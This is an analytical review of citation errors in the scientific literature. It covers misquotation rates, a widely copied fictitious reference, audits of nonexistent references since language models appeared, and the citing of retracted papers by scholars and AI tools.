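The rates in the last column lie between 6 and 10%, although the researchers defined the category differently and worked in different fields. The totals vary more because they include cases on which researchers disagree, such as missing nuances and methods citations. Rates still vary widely around the averages. In medicine, the prediction interval for major errors alone runs from 2 to 26%.

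People who write about quotation error also misreport it. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, said in a 2025 speech that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited findings (Schneider, 2025, *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*). That figure comes from Baethge and Jergas, who covered only medicine and included minor errors that don't undermine the claim. Thorp's generalization is still close to what researchers have found in other fields. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2015 figure of 25.4%, more than a year after its original authors recalculated it. Wakeling and colleagues say Mogull warned about error rates per article, but Mogull's recalculation was about rates per reference.

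### What makes misreporting more likely

Checking citations by hand is slow, and the samples are usually too small to show when authors are most likely to make mistakes. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) automated the comparison. The program selected sentences that report a finding and end with a single citation, then found sentences in the cited paper that state results or conclusions. A language model trained on scientific claims scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (the same claim). The program kept the highest score for each citation, since authors rarely indicate which sentence they are citing. Across about 13 million pairs, scores clustered around 3.5.

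Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are not an error rate. A fair summary can score lower than a near-copy, and a correct citation can score badly if the program misses the passage that supports it. In their example of a low score, 2.8, the citing sentence is about why brain scans of the same person vary, while the sentence matched to it from the cited paper is about the different scanners that researchers use. The cited paper may well discuss why scans vary somewhere else.

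The scores are more useful for comparing groups of citations. Authors represented their own papers more faithfully than other people's, and did better with recent papers, freely available papers and papers from their own field. Scores were lower when the first author was more senior. Cobb and colleagues found no such link in psychology, but they studied only 89 articles, probably too few to reveal a small effect.

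Chen and colleagues also tested whether claims degrade as they pass from paper to paper. They matched about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim in the same source. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, an earlier paper that had cited that source. Papers with an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, a very small difference on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored lower still when the intermediary had reported the claim badly. A few claims could still have been badly distorted even though the average difference was small.

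Researchers know less about why individual authors make mistakes. Baethge and Jergas, who are also editors, mention time pressure, misreading and references left in the wrong place after a revision. Respondents to the survey by Wakeling and colleagues blamed authors who were new to a topic or had read only an abstract, and some admitted that the cited paper might have been unclear. One suspected the authors had cited an article only because its title contained the word "transporter". These are mostly guesses, since the respondents could not know what the citing authors had read.

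### A critique cited as an endorsement

*Case study in major quotation errors* (Stang, Jonas and Poole, 2018) describes how scholars cited a commentary as saying the opposite of what it said. Stang, an epidemiologist, had published the commentary in 2010 on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, which rates the quality of observational studies from 0 to 9. Systematic reviewers use such ratings to decide how far to trust the studies they combine. Stang concluded that the scale was unacceptable for this purpose and that its use might produce "highly arbitrary results". By December 2016, other papers had cited the commentary 1,250 times.

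Stang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 of these papers, of which 96 were systematic reviews. Ninety-four of the reviews cited the commentary as if it supported the use of the scale. One of the other two also cited it in favor of the scale in the methods section, but mentioned its criticisms in the discussion.

The scale's developers had posted it on a web page but never published it in a peer-reviewed journal. Authors who wanted a reference for it could easily find Stang's commentary in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, but the entry had no abstract to show what the commentary said. Stang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of these authors had not read it. Some may have copied the reference from one another's papers. Papers that directly or indirectly cited five early papers misquoting the commentary made up 41% of those at the third step of the citation chain,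 though Stang and colleagues did not check whether they repeated the error.

In 51 of the 96 reviews, the authors used the scale to sort studies into categories such as high quality, although its developers had never set a threshold, and in seven they excluded studies with low scores. The misquotation probably did not cause this, because the authors seem to have chosen the scale before looking for a reference. But it hid a published objection from anyone who trusted the citation.

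A rate of 98% is far from typical, and Stang had an obvious reason to investigate this commentary. Baethge and Jergas exclude studies of how authors cite a single paper because researchers tend to choose papers they already know people misquote. In the single-paper studies that Wakeling and colleagues review, the rate is as low as 7.8%, for a guideline on combining brain-imaging studies.

### How much the errors matter

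Baethge and Jergas report the results of an earlier study by Baethge (2020), which graded wrong quotations by their importance to the message of the citing paper. It rated 21% as highly important, 74% as intermediate and 5% as negligible. If the same proportions held throughout medicine, the share of all quotations that are both wrong and highly important would be

0.169 × 0.21 ≈ 0.035,

or about one in 28. This is a rough guess. Baethge's sample consisted of quotations of psychiatric articles and had an error rate of 40%, the highest in the recent surveys that Wakeling and colleagues review. The grades also describe the importance of the quotation, so a trivial slip in a central quotation would count as highly important.

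Baethge and Jergas admit that there is little firm evidence of how these errors affect science or patients. The best-known case of harm concerns a short letter from 1980 on opioid use among hospital inpatients. According to Chen and colleagues, other authors had cited it more than 600 times by 2017, often as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe, but fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting. The citations helped create a belief that addiction was rare, which contributed to the opioid epidemic. Some surveys would grade this kind of missing qualification as a minor error, but minor errors can evidently do serious damage when hundreds of authors make the same one. An error rate that counts each quotation separately does not measure this combined effect.

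### Are the raters too strict?

People who look for citation errors may find too many. One reason, according to *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which describes an automated checker, is that a citing sentence often contains information that the source was never meant to support, or combines several claims. Reviewers may also mark down differences in nuance that many readers would let pass. Cobb and colleagues, for example, marked down a claim that the family is often the most influential setting in which young people learn about their heritage culture, because the cited study had found the family influential but had not compared it with other settings.

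Baethge and Jergas accept that there is no gold standard and that raters have to use judgment, but they reply that most studies had clear definitions and two independent raters, and that checking a quotation is often straightforward. They also think their total is more likely too low than too high, because many raters stopped at the first error in a quotation and none looked for uncited claims that needed a citation. Adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished raised the total to 18.7%. In the 2015 analysis, the error rate was 29.9% in studies with random sampling and more than one rater and 21.5% in the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

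Their main evidence is agreement between raters. Seven studies reported kappa, which measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.73, which by convention counts as good. In practice it still leaves a fair amount of disagreement. Suppose two raters each flag 17% of quotations as wrong. By chance alone they would agree on 0.17² + 0.83², or about 72% of them. A kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on

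0.72 + 0.73 × (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.92

and disagree on about 8%. Each rater alone accounts for half the disagreements, so more than a fifth of the quotations that one rater flags would pass the other.

Counts of minor errors are much less certain. Jergas and Baethge found only one study that reported agreement on minor errors separately, and its kappa was 0.26. If two raters each flag 8% of quotations as minor errors, the same calculation implies that each would flag only about a third of the quotations the other flagged. Liu, Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed definitions for nine types of citation error, but their annotators still disagreed on some cases, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.76.

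Agreement between raters also cannot rule out that they were too strict, since two equally strict raters will agree. The survey by Wakeling and colleagues is a better test because it asked the cited authors, who know what their own papers show. They were not especially pedantic, since 43.7% of those who thought a citation oversimplified their work still considered it appropriate. Yet they rejected 16.6% of citations overall, almost the same share as the raters in medicine. The match is partly coincidence, because some authors objected for reasons other than misreporting, for example that the citation should have gone to someone else's paper.

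A study led by Vedrana Pavlovic, which Wakeling and colleagues also review, supports the opposite conclusion. Three researchers screened 7,438 citations of 27 highly cited biomedical papers and sent suspected errors to each paper's first author. The final error rate was 9.2%. Since the first authors saw only suspected errors, their judgment could lower the count but not raise it. Famous papers may also be easier to cite correctly. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary surveys include some errors that the cited author would forgive. The objection is therefore reasonable for totals and minor errors but weaker for major errors, because the cited authors themselves said that their work was unrelated to the claim or contradicted it in 8.1% of cases.

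### The baseline after ChatGPT

Baethge and Jergas analyzed quotations published between 1984 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They suggest their estimate may be among the last "largely unafflicted by AI". The citing papers in the survey by Wakeling and colleagues date from 2018 to 2020. Both figures are therefore based on papers written without today's language models, as a human baseline requires.

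More recent papers would make a worse baseline, because an unknown share of their authors used AI to search, summarize or write. If AI assistants make more quotation errors than people, they will raise the error rate in the literature, which will set an easier standard for later assistants. Zhao and colleagues used older papers as a comparison for nonexistent references. The same method could also work for quotation errors if raters graded old and new papers by the same rules, preferably without knowing which were which. Until someone does this, the flat trend since the 1980s is a reason to think the old figure still describes authors who do not use AI.

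The human error rate is a better baseline for some uses of AI than for others. Most of the 46 studies examined original research articles, and few looked at reviews, which are closer to what an assistant writes when asked to summarize a literature. The rate also comes from published papers, which coauthors, reviewers and editors had a chance to correct. Comparing an assistant's unedited draft with these papers is therefore a harder test than comparing it with a human author's first draft, although the commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale shows how much reviewers and editors can miss.

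Baethge and Jergas warn that AI may spread human misquotations to the extent that it relies on the written record. An assistant that learned about Stang's commentary from the 94 reviews would report that Stang endorsed the scale, and a rater who checked the answer against those reviews would mark it correct.

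## References to works that do not exist, before and after language models

People often make mistakes in references, but the cited work nearly always exists. Auditors who compared papers from before and after the spread of ChatGPT found few references to nonexistent works in the older papers and many more in recent ones. They disagree widely about how common these references are now. For one archive of biomedical papers, one team's estimate for a single month is twice what another team found in three years.

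### Garbled references to real works

Elizabeth Wager and Philippa Middleton reviewed 66 surveys of reference accuracy in medical journals. The median survey found bibliographic errors in 38% of references, according to Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*. Individual surveys found error rates from 4% to 67%, according to citation-audit's *Citation accuracy* (2026), the background notes to an automated citation checker. Wager and Middleton finished searching for surveys in 2007, so all these errors predate language models.

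Most of the errors are small. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked one issue of an Indian journal of pediatric surgery and found errors in 29 of 106 references. The most common error was a wrong coauthor's name, which occurred in 22 cases. Seven references had the wrong first author and two had the wrong journal. A reader could probably still find nearly all of these papers. Mohta excluded another eight references, mostly to textbooks and similar publications, because she could not check them. A program that treated every failed search as proof of fabrication would have counted all eight as fabricated.

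Some bibliographic errors make a real work hard to trace. In the 1985 survey by de Lacey and colleagues, 24% of references had an error, and according to citation-audit, 8% were major, meaning they prevented readers from identifying the source. To a reader, such a reference looks the same as one to a paper that does not exist.

### A made-up example that hundreds of papers cited

Authors cited nonexistent works before language models. Mogull quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary". The best-documented case is "The art of writing a scientific article", attributed to Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton and dated 2000, which the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference.

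Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, noticed a reference in a journal's instructions because the first author had almost the same name as a former colleague. He could not find the article, which did not exist, but he found hundreds of papers that cited it. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, counted 398 such papers in the Web of Science, a large citation index. Two years later the total had passed 500, as Harzing reported in *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019). Google Scholar, which covers more publications, showed 1,180 citations in November 2020, according to Books We Read (2020), a Rutgers University blog.

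Harzing found the explanation after noticing that the Van der Geer reference was often the first or last in the list. Elsevier's template for conference papers ended with it as a sample reference, and authors who typed their papers into the template forgot to delete it. Some also left in the sample book and book chapter. Nearly 90% of the 398 citing papers were in conference proceedings, and almost two-thirds of those were in Procedia, an Elsevier series with little quality control.

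Forgetfulness does not explain every citation of the phantom. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that cited it, and eight of those 12 used it to support statements on unrelated subjects, including semiconductors, blood pressure and resistance to cancer drugs. Harzing suspects that numbered references made the mistake hard to notice, and that a software bug may have contributed. A leftover entry at the top of a numbered list would take the number 1, and the first citation in the text would then point to it.

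These figures imply that about 240 of the 85,000 Procedia papers, or one in 350, cited the phantom. That is not far below the rate of one in 277 that the *Lancet* audit found in biomedical papers from early 2026. However, Procedia was an extreme case, and those papers all contained the same copied phantom, whereas recent papers contain thousands of different ones.

### Counting references that nobody can find

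Automated searches for invented references can produce alarmingly high counts by flagging real ones. In January 2026 Kemal İlter, who studies information systems in Turkey, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found. İlter withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The original program had extracted the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text corrupted the identifiers. None of the 939 citations it flagged was a fabricated reference.

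İlter then read the references from the authors' source files, checked the doubtful ones individually, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references (0.14%). Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. The automated part of the new audit had also missed most of them, recording eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. One gave the correct arXiv number of a real 2023 paper, *Self-Refine*, but had an invented list of authors and a longer title.

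Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by not judging individual references at all. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and put them through four steps:

1. They looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This left 4.9% of the references unmatched.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were probably not academic references, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
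3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers had consistently cited the same title.

The last step would accept the Van der Geer article, since hundreds of papers cite it. The method therefore misses any invented reference that enough authors have copied.

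Even so, some real references remained unmatched. The unmatched share was roughly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and Zhao and colleagues count only the increase over these ordinary failures:

share of nonexistent references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models.

If 0.8% of references had been unmatched in 2021 and 1.2% were unmatched now, the estimate would be 0.4%. The results for August 2025 were:

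| Archive | Papers | References | Estimated share nonexistent | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

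Zhao and colleagues assumed that these trends continued to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the monthly total, so the annual estimate depends mostly on one archive and on scaling up a sample. The SSRN rate is much higher than the others but less certain, because 767 nonexistent references at a rate of 1.91% would mean only about 40,000 references in total that month, far fewer than the archive's size would suggest.

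The method assumes that ordinary failures would have stayed at their old level without AI, but they may not have. In İlter's sample, about a quarter of the references that needed individual checking were to blog posts, technical reports and other material outside the academic indexes. If authors cite more of this material than they used to, the unmatched share will rise even if nobody invents references. The second step should remove much of this material, and Zhao and colleagues report that further tests gave consistent results. They also consider their estimate a lower bound, because they count only references with nonexistent titles.

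The increase was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it depended on the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants, which collect references automatically. In the *Lancet* audit, Topaz and colleagues instead point to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That delay cannot explain the same timing on arXiv, where papers appear soon after submission. Even for journals, 200 days after ChatGPT's release was June 2023, about a year before the steepest increase began.

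### Who cites nonexistent works

Many unmatched references are ordinary failures, so Zhao and colleagues could not simply compare papers that had them with papers that did not. They gave each unmatched reference a probability *p* of coming from a language model and a probability *q* = 1 − *p* of being an ordinary failure. In the example above, *p* would be 0.4 / 1.2, or one third. They then estimated

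*y* = constant + field + month + β*p* + θ*q* + error,

where *y* is some characteristic of the paper or its authors. For references that matched, *p* and *q* are both zero, so β measures how far the papers with invented references differ from similar papers without them.

By 2022, the senior authors on these papers had published 62.1% fewer papers than the comparison group on arXiv and 73.2% fewer on SSRN, but only 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. Less experienced authors know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a cited paper does not exist. By 2025 these senior authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group, so the people most likely to introduce invented references are also producing many more papers than before.

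Rates of nonexistent references were highest in computer science and the social sciences, where other researchers have found heavy use of AI for writing. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more nonexistent references. The correlation was 0.441, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same association held for individual papers. Among biomedical journals, rates were markedly higher in the least influential tenth and markedly lower in the most influential tenth. Rates in between ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear pattern.

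Experienced researchers can also miss fabricated references. Topaz studies AI and knew that chatbots invent sources, so he checked the references after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that a journal editor still found a fake reference the chatbot had added. This led Topaz to start the *Lancet* audit.

### The *Lancet* audit

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Topaz's team tried to identify each invented reference. They used the 2,471,758 papers that PubMed Central's open-access collection added between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. According to their letter, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. For each one, they retrieved the paper with that number and compared its details with the reference.

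If the two did not match, filters removed parsing errors, and a language model screened out informal versions of real titles. For example, one author had shortened "during the transition to early adulthood" to "in young adults" in a title about depression and anxiety. The team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four contained it, and as an error if the title was real but had the wrong identifier.

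The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, about one in 24,000. Three reviewers checked 500 results without seeing the program's verdicts and confirmed 91% of its findings. On that basis, about 360 of the 4,046 are probably false alarms. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Affected papers also contained more fabricated references, averaging 1.1 each in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026. Over the same period, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4.0 to 56.9.

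CIDRAP reported that rates were 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000. These must be counts of affected papers rather than of fabricated references, because there were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers overall. Reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz told 林, so their rate per reference may be no higher.

### One archive, two very different counts

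Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers added to PubMed Central in August 2025 alone contained 8,140 nonexistent references. Topaz's team found half as many in three years. Topaz's team examined about 66,000 papers a month and Zhao's estimate implies slightly fewer, so the number of papers does not explain the difference. Timing explains some of it, since fabricated references were rare at the start of the three years. But even at the rate Topaz's team found in late 2025, 51.3 per 10,000 papers, a month's papers would contain about 340, and Zhao's estimate is 24 times as high.

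The main reason is probably the restriction to references with PubMed identifiers. Publishers and archives usually add these numbers by matching each reference to PubMed's records, and a paper that does not exist should have no match. A fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number, either through a matching error or because a language model had supplied the number. Most fabricated references would therefore be among the 28.5 million that the team excluded, although the letter describes these as mostly websites, books and similar material.

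*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* understates the restriction. Its table comparing the two audits lists Topaz's team as verifying references with either a DOI, the standard identifier for published articles, or a PubMed number, but according to the letter, a PubMed number was required.

It's possible to test whether the excluded references could account for the gap. The team excluded about 760,000 references a month. For these to contain the missing 7,800,

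7,800 / 760,000 ≈ 1.0%

of them would have to be fabricated. That seems high for a group made up mostly of websites and books, but not impossible.

The estimate of 8,140 may also be too high, because any growth in real but unindexed references would inflate it. Smaller audits with manual checks give a rough comparison. Xu and colleagues found 739 invalid citations at leading computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, or 0.03% of those they examined. İlter found 0.14%. Bienz and colleagues found 38 in 353 papers from 2025, which would be between 0.1 and 0.4% if papers had 30 to 100 references each. The PubMed Central estimate of 0.27% is near the top of this range, even though biomedical authors probably use AI less than computer scientists do. The true number for PubMed Central is probably between the two counts, and the *Lancet* audit is better evidence of the trend than of the total.

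### Conferences and other recent counts

Computer scientists have audited their own conferences most closely. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all 17,842 papers at three computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, but only the references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own publications. A program flagged 2,950 papers, and manual checks confirmed at least one nonexistent reference in 295 of them. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the last of the conferences.

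Xu and colleagues found a smaller rise. An average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained invalid citations, compared with 1.61% in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the AI-detection company GPTZero confirmed at least 100 invented references in NeurIPS 2025 papers, in about 1.1% of those it checked.

Later counts show no decline. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* identified 30 nonexistent references in 14 papers, all of them recent. The field's main American conference had three such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University examined 136,000 articles and found that one in 1,400 had a nonexistent reference in 2023 and one in 200 in 2026. Several of the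 authors told the magazine they had asked a chatbot an innocent question, such as whether they had overlooked an important source.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

The *Lancet* figures give a simple first estimate. If the 2023 rate represents everything other than AI, the share of the latest rate above that level is

(56.9 − 4.0) / 56.9 ≈ 0.93, or 93%.

The 2023 baseline is too high for two reasons. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so papers written with its help could have appeared in journals by the middle of 2023, and Zhao and colleagues found unmatched references already rising that year. False alarms also make up a larger share of the baseline than of the latest rate. If they were spread evenly over the three years, they would account for about 1.5 of the 4.0 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023. Correcting both problems would raise the 93%, though to no more than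 100%, and the larger uncertainty is that the true figure could be lower than 93%.

Other causes may have grown since 2023. Topaz's team mention paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts, and changes in which journals the index covers. In one surgical journal they found 11 papers from 2025 with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references, on subjects ranging from gene editing to gut bacteria. If the causes unrelated to AI had grown by a factor *k*, the share left for AI would be

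1 − 4.0*k* / 56.9.

A threefold increase in everything else would reduce AI's share to 79%, and reducing it to about half would take a sevenfold increase. Growth on that scale in three years seems unlikely without AI, and paper mills may use language models to write their manuscripts.

Sakai and colleagues warn that authors can also pick up an invented reference by copying it from Google Scholar, a reference manager or another paper. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a program for checking manuscripts, cites Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate that 70 to 90% of citations are copied from other papers' lists. Xu and colleagues found the same fabricated citation in 16 papers. If a language model invented it for one paper and people copied it into the other 15, a count of AI's own output would include only one of the 16, even though AI started the problem.

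The same calculation gives different answers for other audits:

| Audit | Measure | Earlier level | Latest level | Share above earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 4.0 (2023) | 56.9 (early 2026) | 93% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers affected | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) | 89% |
| Cursor | Articles affected | 0.07% (2023) | 0.5% (2026) | 86% |
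| Bienz and colleagues | Papers affected | 0% (2021) | 3.7% (2025) | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | Papers affected | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) | 45% |

Xu and colleagues' result is the strongest reason to doubt that nearly all references to nonexistent works come from AI. The result is partly explained by their earlier period, which includes two years when authors could already use ChatGPT. They also counted a reference as invalid if no source had a sufficiently similar title, so their count could include real works whose titles people had badly garbled. Bienz and colleagues ignored small errors in titles and found no such references in 2021, although they looked at only four conferences.

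None of these audits can prove that a language model wrote a particular reference. The evidence for AI use comes from timing, the link with AI-style writing and authors' admissions. Some papers also include web links with the tag that ChatGPT adds, and Bienz and colleagues got nearly 17,000 results when they searched Google Scholar for such links. A tagged source may be real, but the number of results shows how commonly people paste a chatbot's sources into their papers.

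### A human rate for nonexistent references

If parity applies to each type of error separately, judging an assistant's invented references requires a human rate for the same error. The lowest estimate comes from the *Lancet* audit. The audited papers averaged 39 references with PubMed identifiers, so the 2023 rate of 4.0 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about one in 98,000 references. This is certainly too low for all references, because most fabrications would have no identifier. If the audit missed the same share of fabrications in 2023 as the comparison with Zhao and colleagues suggests it missed in 2025, the rate would be 24 times as high, or about one in 4,000.

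Xu and colleagues' figures for 2020 to 2024 give a similar rate, about one in 3,600, assuming that affected papers had as many invalid citations each then as in the whole period. The agreement is partly luck, since the two calculations depend on different rough assumptions. Both include some AI-generated references, so authors working without AI probably had a lower rate. On the available evidence, an assistant that invented one reference in 1,000 would do worse than people, even if it got far more page numbers and coauthors right.

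## Citing retracted work: scholars and models

Even an accurately reported source can mislead readers if the journal has retracted it. About one biomedical paper in 200 cites work that was retracted in an earlier year, and roughly 95% of these citations do not mention the retraction. In tests run in 2025, AI research tools also often cited retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. Their error rates look far higher than the human ones, but the testers deliberately asked about subjects with a retracted paper, which most authors seldom come across.

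### How often scholars cite retracted papers

Researchers measure the citation of retracted work by the share of papers that cite any, by the number of citations a retracted paper gains after its retraction notice, or by the share of those citations that mention the retraction. A good result on one measure can coexist with a very bad result on another.

The largest analysis of how many papers cite retracted work is Mohasel Arjomandi's *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), which linked retraction records to an open index of almost two billion citations. Of the biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2023, 103,349 (about 0.5%) cited a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year. Among 10.5 million papers from 2015 to 2023, 2.1% cited something that a journal had retracted by January 2024. The higher figure includes citations made before the retraction, so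 it shouldn't serve as an error rate.

*Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, by Cabanac and Weber-Boer, reports that the share of articles citing retracted work rose from 0.18% in 2005 to 1.69% in 2024, although its own counts for 2024 (13,927 of 983,837 articles) give 1.4%. The figures appear to include citations of papers retracted in the same calendar year as the citing article, so some researchers may have submitted their articles before the retraction notice came out. There was also more retracted work to cite by 2024, since journals retracted 13,210 papers in 2023, more than in any earlier year.

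By their counts, 15,339 of 33.1 million references in 2024 were to retracted papers, or about one in 2,200. That is nearly twice the rough human rate of one in 4,000 for nonexistent references.

Most retracted papers gain few citations after the notice. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) followed 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed until August 2020. After the year of retraction, the median paper gained two citations. The mean was higher, at 6.2, because a few papers gained hundreds. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a random sample of 397 retracted papers. Of these, 53% were cited at least a year after retraction, but one paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations.

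Papers lose citations as they age, so we cannot tell from these counts whether the notices had any effect. To test this, Mohasel Arjomandi matched 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journal and year. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and to 0.47 a year later, almost two-thirds below its level before retraction.

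A 2026 preprint on more than 170 articles by one author reached the opposite conclusion. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, neither retractions nor milder notices seemed to stop other researchers from citing the articles. But The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* reports that citations peaked about four to five years after publication with or without a notice, and that the notices came after five years on average. Citations were about to fall anyway, so an effect would have been hard to see. The matched comparison is stronger evidence because it covers thousands of authors and looks only at retractions. The effect may also depend on how well known the paper is. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose a larger share of their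 citations after retraction than little-cited ones.

Hsiao and Schneider also provide the best figure for how many citations mention the retraction. They took 13,252 passages from open-access articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. A program searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", and checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice. After reading the matches, they found that 722 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The search might have missed an author who called a study "discredited", but smaller studies of ordinary retracted papers mostly found similar rates.

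Articles that cite a notorious paper are more likely to mention its retraction. Hsiao and Schneider review a study of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 *Lancet* paper, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Of the articles that cited Wakefield's paper between 2011 and 2018, after its full retraction, 72% mentioned the retraction.

### Which of these citations are mistakes

Many authors have good reasons to cite retracted work. In the passages that acknowledged a retraction, authors most often cited the retracted paper as related work or as an example of bad science. Others explained why they had left it out of a review, or tried to reproduce its result. A checker that counted every such citation as an error would penalize authors for warning their readers.

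A citation that doesn't mention the retraction may still support a true claim. Gracia looked at the reasons for about 12,650 retractions. The reasons given in the notices were errors or unreliable results for 27% of the papers, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A finding published twice may be sound, though an author should cite the version that hasn't been retracted.

GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, summarizes a 2025 analysis of 50 systematic reviews that included retracted studies. Most of the retractions came after the review was published, so the reviewers had made no mistake in including those studies. Their conclusions could still be wrong, because removing the retracted study changed the statistical significance of 18 of the 173 pooled results.

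A larger 2025 study known as VITALITY, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from retracted trials. According to *Beyond retractions*, a commentary in the *BMJ*, removing the retracted trials from the pooled results that included them reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of those results and changed the significance of 16%. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* adds that evidence from 68 of the distorted reviews appeared in 157 clinical guideline documents, and that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

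### Why authors miss the notice

Some authors submit a manuscript before the work it cites is retracted. Hsiao and Schneider excluded citations from the year of retraction for this reason, but medical journals take a median of 224 days to publish a manuscript, and sometimes almost three years. If a work is retracted in December, a paper citing it the following January still counts, though its authors had little time to change it.

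Other authors never see a notice. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) explains that publishers label withdrawn papers in different ways, and that copies on preprint servers and personal websites may carry no label at all. A PDF saved before the retraction won't have one either. Authors who copy references from other papers' lists, as many do, are even less likely to notice a retraction.

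The evidence on these causes is mostly indirect. Citations appeared in much the same parts of articles before and after retraction, which suggests that most authors didn't know about the retraction. The high rate of acknowledgment for the well-known retraction of Wakefield's paper also supports this explanation, though many people cited the paper because of the scandal.

A retracted finding can also spread without a direct citation. Hsiao and Schneider review a case study of 35 articles that described a retracted paper's methods or results. Of the 161 articles that cited those 35, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so checking their reference lists would not reveal the problem.

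Citing retracted work is weak evidence of wider carelessness or fraud. Mohasel Arjomandi found that 0.27% of papers citing one retracted paper were themselves retracted over the next 33 months, compared with 0.035% of papers citing none. Within the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were about three times as high for papers citing any retracted work. But more than 99% of the papers that cited retracted work were not retracted in that time, and 84% of the papers that were retracted had cited none.

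### What models know without a search

A model that works from memory has information about a retraction only if that information was in its training data. Gracia searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, the collection contains no mention of the retraction. An AI model did nearly all the reading for this study, but Gracia tested the title matching on 150 cases, and 145 were correct.

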